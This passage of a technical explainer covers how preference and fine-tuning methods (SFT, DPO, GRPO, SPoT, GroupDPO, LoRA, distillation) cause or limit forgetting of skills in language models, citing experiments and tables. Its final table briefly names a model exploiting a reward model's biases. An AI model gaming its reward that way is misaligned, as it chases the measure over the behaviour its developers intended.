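Sampling answers once at the start was not enough, because the stored answers stop being typical of the model as it changes. Sampling new answers at the start of each pass largely solved the problem for SFT, and accuracy on the target task matched that of SFT on a larger model's answers. A developer using DPO could also generate and label new pairs before each pass, though the study did not test DPO.

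The two small models trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, 20 times the rate for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. The higher rate may have made their scores drop more under SFT, but GRPO used the same rate and did little harm. The 8-billion-parameter Llama lost even more under SFT on the larger model's answers, between 28 and 39 points, so these results provide no evidence that small models forget more.

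On-policy training does less damage partly because the gradient ∇log π(y|x), averaged over a model's own answers, is exactly zero. If a habit such as using bullet points has no effect on the reward, updates strengthen it in some answers and weaken it in others, and these changes cancel on average. SFT on another model's answers reinforces all of that model's habits that appear in them.

When bad answers are sampled from the model itself, training also penalizes each one less often as it becomes less likely. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 30% of the time. Once training has reduced this to 1%, the answer seldom appears and so seldom triggers another update. A fixed dataset includes the same rejected answer on every pass, however unlikely it has become. Penalizing answers that are still likely also avoids the squeezing effect.

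### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that on-policy training forgets less because it finds a solution close to the original model. An invented question with two correct answers illustrates the point:

| Answer | Original model | Own correct answers, reweighted | Teacher's answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 |
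| B (correct) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 |
| C (wrong) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| KL from original | – | 0.69 | 2.30 |

Both trained models are always correct, but the one that imitates a teacher who writes only B moves much further from the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward reaches the correct policy closest to the starting model.

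In experiments that trained Qwen2.5-3B on maths, chemistry and tool use with dozens of settings, KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes 96%, but that figure comes from a small network that classified images of digits. In that network, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when it used the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions, so the choice of answers mattered more than the algorithm.

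In the chemistry experiment, the preference method SimPO, trained on correct and incorrect answers from outside sources, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Reinforcement learning that used only the model's own correct answers preserved skills about as well as GRPO. Learning from incorrect answers therefore neither caused the forgetting nor prevented it.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama on general knowledge, SFT on its own answers gave a lower KL than SFT on the larger model's answers (39 against 48) but a bigger loss of other skills. A high KL is therefore a reason to test those skills, but it does not measure how much the model has lost.

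Both studies calculate KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the original model's answers. The usual training penalty is KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages over the trained model's answers. The two can differ greatly, so a developer who wants to predict forgetting should log KL(π_ref ‖ π) as well.

### Correcting the model's own mistakes

A model can't learn from its own correct answers if it never produces any. Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, address this by asking a stronger model to correct the smaller one's mistakes. Their method, SPoT, has three steps:

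1. The small model answers maths problems, and the developer keeps the wrong answers.
2. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, corrects the faulty steps but leaves the rest of the wording alone. The developer discards any correction that is still wrong or in which more than 60% of the text is new.
3. Training uses the correction as the preferred answer and the original mistake as the rejected one.

The third step replaces the DPO loss with

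L = −log σ(r̂₊ − δ) − log σ(δ − r̂₋),

where r̂₊ and r̂₋ are the implicit rewards of the two answers and δ is a running average of the midpoint between them. In the earlier worked example, the rewards were −0.5 and −2.8, and DPO gave the pair a weight of only 0.09. With δ = 0, the new loss raises the preferred answer with a weight of 0.62, so it still works to recover that answer's lost probability. If every pair had those rewards, δ would be −1.65 and the weight would drop to 0.24. The shift therefore gives up some of the protection.

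Lin and Han trained Qwen3-8B on about 4,000 pairs:

| Training | Maths average | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 83.0% |
| SFT on Gemini's own solutions | 41.0% | 79.6% |
| SFT on the corrections | 50.5% | 80.0% |
| DPO on the corrections and mistakes | 46.9% | 84.7% |
| SPoT, δ = 0 | 51.5% | 85.8% |
| SPoT | 52.1% | 84.8% |

SFT on the corrections improved maths but still weakened instruction following, while DPO preserved instruction following without improving maths. SPoT improved both, though accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell from 48.9% to 46.8%. Qwen3-1.7B gained 2 to 5 points on three maths tests and 0.7 points on IFEval.

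Lin and Han attribute the difference between SFT and DPO to the reference model. They tested a loss that used only the corrections, −log σ(r̂₊). Its gradient is weighted by 1 − σ(r̂₊), which starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.12 when the reward reaches 2, whereas SFT does not reduce the weight in this way. With the new loss, IFEval stayed at 83.7%, so the model kept its ability to follow instructions without seeing any rejected answers.

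The learning rate could also explain part of SPoT's advantage over SFT. The SFT runs used 5 × 10⁻⁶, five times SPoT's rate, although Lin and Han tuned the baselines' settings. Running both methods at several matched rates would separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the method.

Lin and Han's result is compatible with the two studies of on-policy training, although they present it as a challenge to them. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that staying close to the original model preserves skills. Chen and colleagues found that GRPO rarely needed an explicit KL penalty, probably because training on the model's own answers already kept it close to the original. Training on fixed answers doesn't keep the model close in this way, so a reference model is more useful there.

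The Gemini corrections cost about $278, and SPoT took about 8 GPU-hours, compared with 104 for GRPO. GRPO gained more on the hardest maths problems but lowered the IFEval score from 83.0% to 81.2%, so on-policy training reduces forgetting but doesn't always prevent it.

### The SFT term and β in GroupDPO

*GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) varied both β and the SFT term on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model. Sixteen open models, with 0.6 to about 120 billion parameters, answered each prompt, and a reward model chose the best and worst answers. *GroupDPO* compared ordinary DPO on one pair with "all-pairs" DPO, which averages the loss over every pairing of eight preferred with eight rejected answers. The table gives scores after one pass through the data.

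| Training | β | SFT term | Maths | Reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | Coding (HumanEval+) | Instructions (IFEval) | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 19.5 | 40.4 | 32.8 | 62.5 | 27.9 |
| SFT on preferred answers | – | – | 20.2 | 49.9 | 56.8 | 58.4 | 29.8 |
| DPO | 2 | No | 10.8 | 40.5 | 28.2 | 56.4 | 24.1 |
| DPO | 2 | Yes | 21.5 | 51.3 | 56.5 | 59.5 | 31.3 |
| DPO | 10 | Yes | 21.4 | 50.5 | 57.5 | 66.7 | 32.8 |
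| All-pairs | 2 | No | 7.6 | 39.6 | 1.6 | 36.4 | 17.5 |
| All-pairs | 2 | Yes | 21.4 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.5 | 30.2 |
| All-pairs | 10 | Yes | 20.9 | 50.5 | 49.5 | 65.4 | 31.2 |
| All-pairs | 15 | Yes | 21.4 | 46.0 | 51.6 | 66.2 | 31.5 |

Removing the SFT term hurt maths and coding most and barely changed the reasoning score. One wrong token can ruin a program or a calculation, so these tasks may be especially sensitive when good answers lose probability. Most of the coding gain came from imitation, since SFT alone raised that score by 24 points.

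Even with the SFT term, instruction following fell below its starting value at β = 2, though it rose above that value at β = 10. These values of β apply to log-probabilities averaged over tokens. If the average gap between the preferred and rejected answers is 0.5 per token, the pair's weight is 0.27 at β = 2 and 0.007 at β = 10, so training stops separating the answers much sooner at β = 10. At β = 15, the model trained with all-pairs DPO followed instructions slightly better but reasoned worse.

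On the Gemma model, Leng and colleagues tested only SFT weights of 0 and 1, and omitted the SFT term only at β = 2, so a larger β might have prevented the collapse without the SFT term. They also don't report chat win rates for these models, so the results show trade-offs between skills but not how much skill a model loses for each preference gain.

An SFT term can reduce performance in other settings. Lin and Han found that DPO with an SFT loss lowered Qwen3-8B's IFEval score from 83.0% to 81.5%. A likely reason is that Qwen3-8B was already well trained, so imitation was more likely to weaken its existing skills, while the Gemma model could still improve a lot by imitating stronger models' answers.

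### LoRA, low learning rates and early stopping

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on code and maths and found that LoRA preserved its existing skills better than full fine-tuning, but usually learned less. LoRA does not guarantee that skills survive, since Yuan's routing collapse happened under it. Small changes to the weights can greatly alter the output. In the digit network, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of the weight changes explained only 34–58% of the variation in forgetting, depending on how they measured size.

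LoRA's more dependable advantage is that a developer can switch off the matrices it adds. Software could use them for chat and return to the original weights for a task that preference training damaged. This takes little extra memory, but the software needs a way to identify the type of each request.

Lowering the learning rate involves a similar trade-off. When Chen and colleagues reduced the rate for SFT on a model's own initial answers from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵, the model forgot less but did not reach as high an accuracy on the new task as before, even with ten passes through the data instead of two.

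Early stopping can preserve the gains from a run that later collapses. Leng and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B without an SFT term, using a loss that widens the gap between the average preferred and average rejected answer. The model's overall score rose from 39.0 to 42.2 by step 200, then fell to 2.1 by step 1,139. With the SFT term at the same β, the score was 49.8 at step 500 and 47.8 at the end. Stopping at step 200 would have avoided the collapse, but adding the SFT term also produced a higher score. Early stopping also cannot preserve a skill that is lost before preference performance improves. In Yuan's runs, routing accuracy fell almost from the start.

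### Distillation from a larger model

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The simplest version is SFT on the larger model's answers, which carries the risks of any off-policy training. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on the 70-billion-parameter model's arithmetic solutions.

In on-policy distillation, the small model writes an answer and the larger model supplies its probabilities for each next token. Training then moves the small model's probabilities towards the larger model's at each position in that answer. This gives feedback on every token, whereas a preference pair gives one judgement on two whole answers.

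In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team post-trained its smaller Qwen3 models with off-policy and then on-policy distillation, instead of the longer sequence with reinforcement learning that it used for the largest ones. The team said it chose distillation because it gave better results and used about a tenth of the GPU time. On-policy distillation needs the teacher's token probabilities and, in its usual form, a vocabulary shared by the teacher and student. Lin and Han designed SPoT for cases where only the teacher's written answers are available.

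Hugging Face combined imitation with preference training for SmolLM3. Reasoning examples were scarce in some subjects, so the developers generated more with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 for SFT. For the reasoning preference pairs, they took preferred answers from the same model and rejected ones from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3. They chose Anchored Preference Optimization over DPO because it was more stable and scored higher in their own tests.

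### Matching the method to the damage

The best choice depends on what went wrong and what the developer still has. If an earlier checkpoint still has the missing skill, averaging is usually the first test that takes the least compute, because it requires no new training run.

| Damage | Method to try first | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier checkpoint had the skill | Weight averaging | May give back some of the preference gain |
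| A known task or answer format is deteriorating | Mixing in examples of it | Protects only what the examples cover |
| Many skills decline as the model imitates other models' answers | New answers from the current model before each pass | Sampling and labelling cost more |
| The model cannot produce correct answers to learn from | Corrected mistakes or on-policy distillation | Needs a stronger model |
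| Good answers lose probability to worse ones | SFT term, or CHES filtering of pairs that are too alike | The SFT term can weaken other skills |
| The margin keeps growing after quality peaks | Early stopping, or a bounded target such as IPO's | May stop useful learning |
| The model exploits a reward model's biases | Written penalties or reward shaping | Does not restore unrelated skills |
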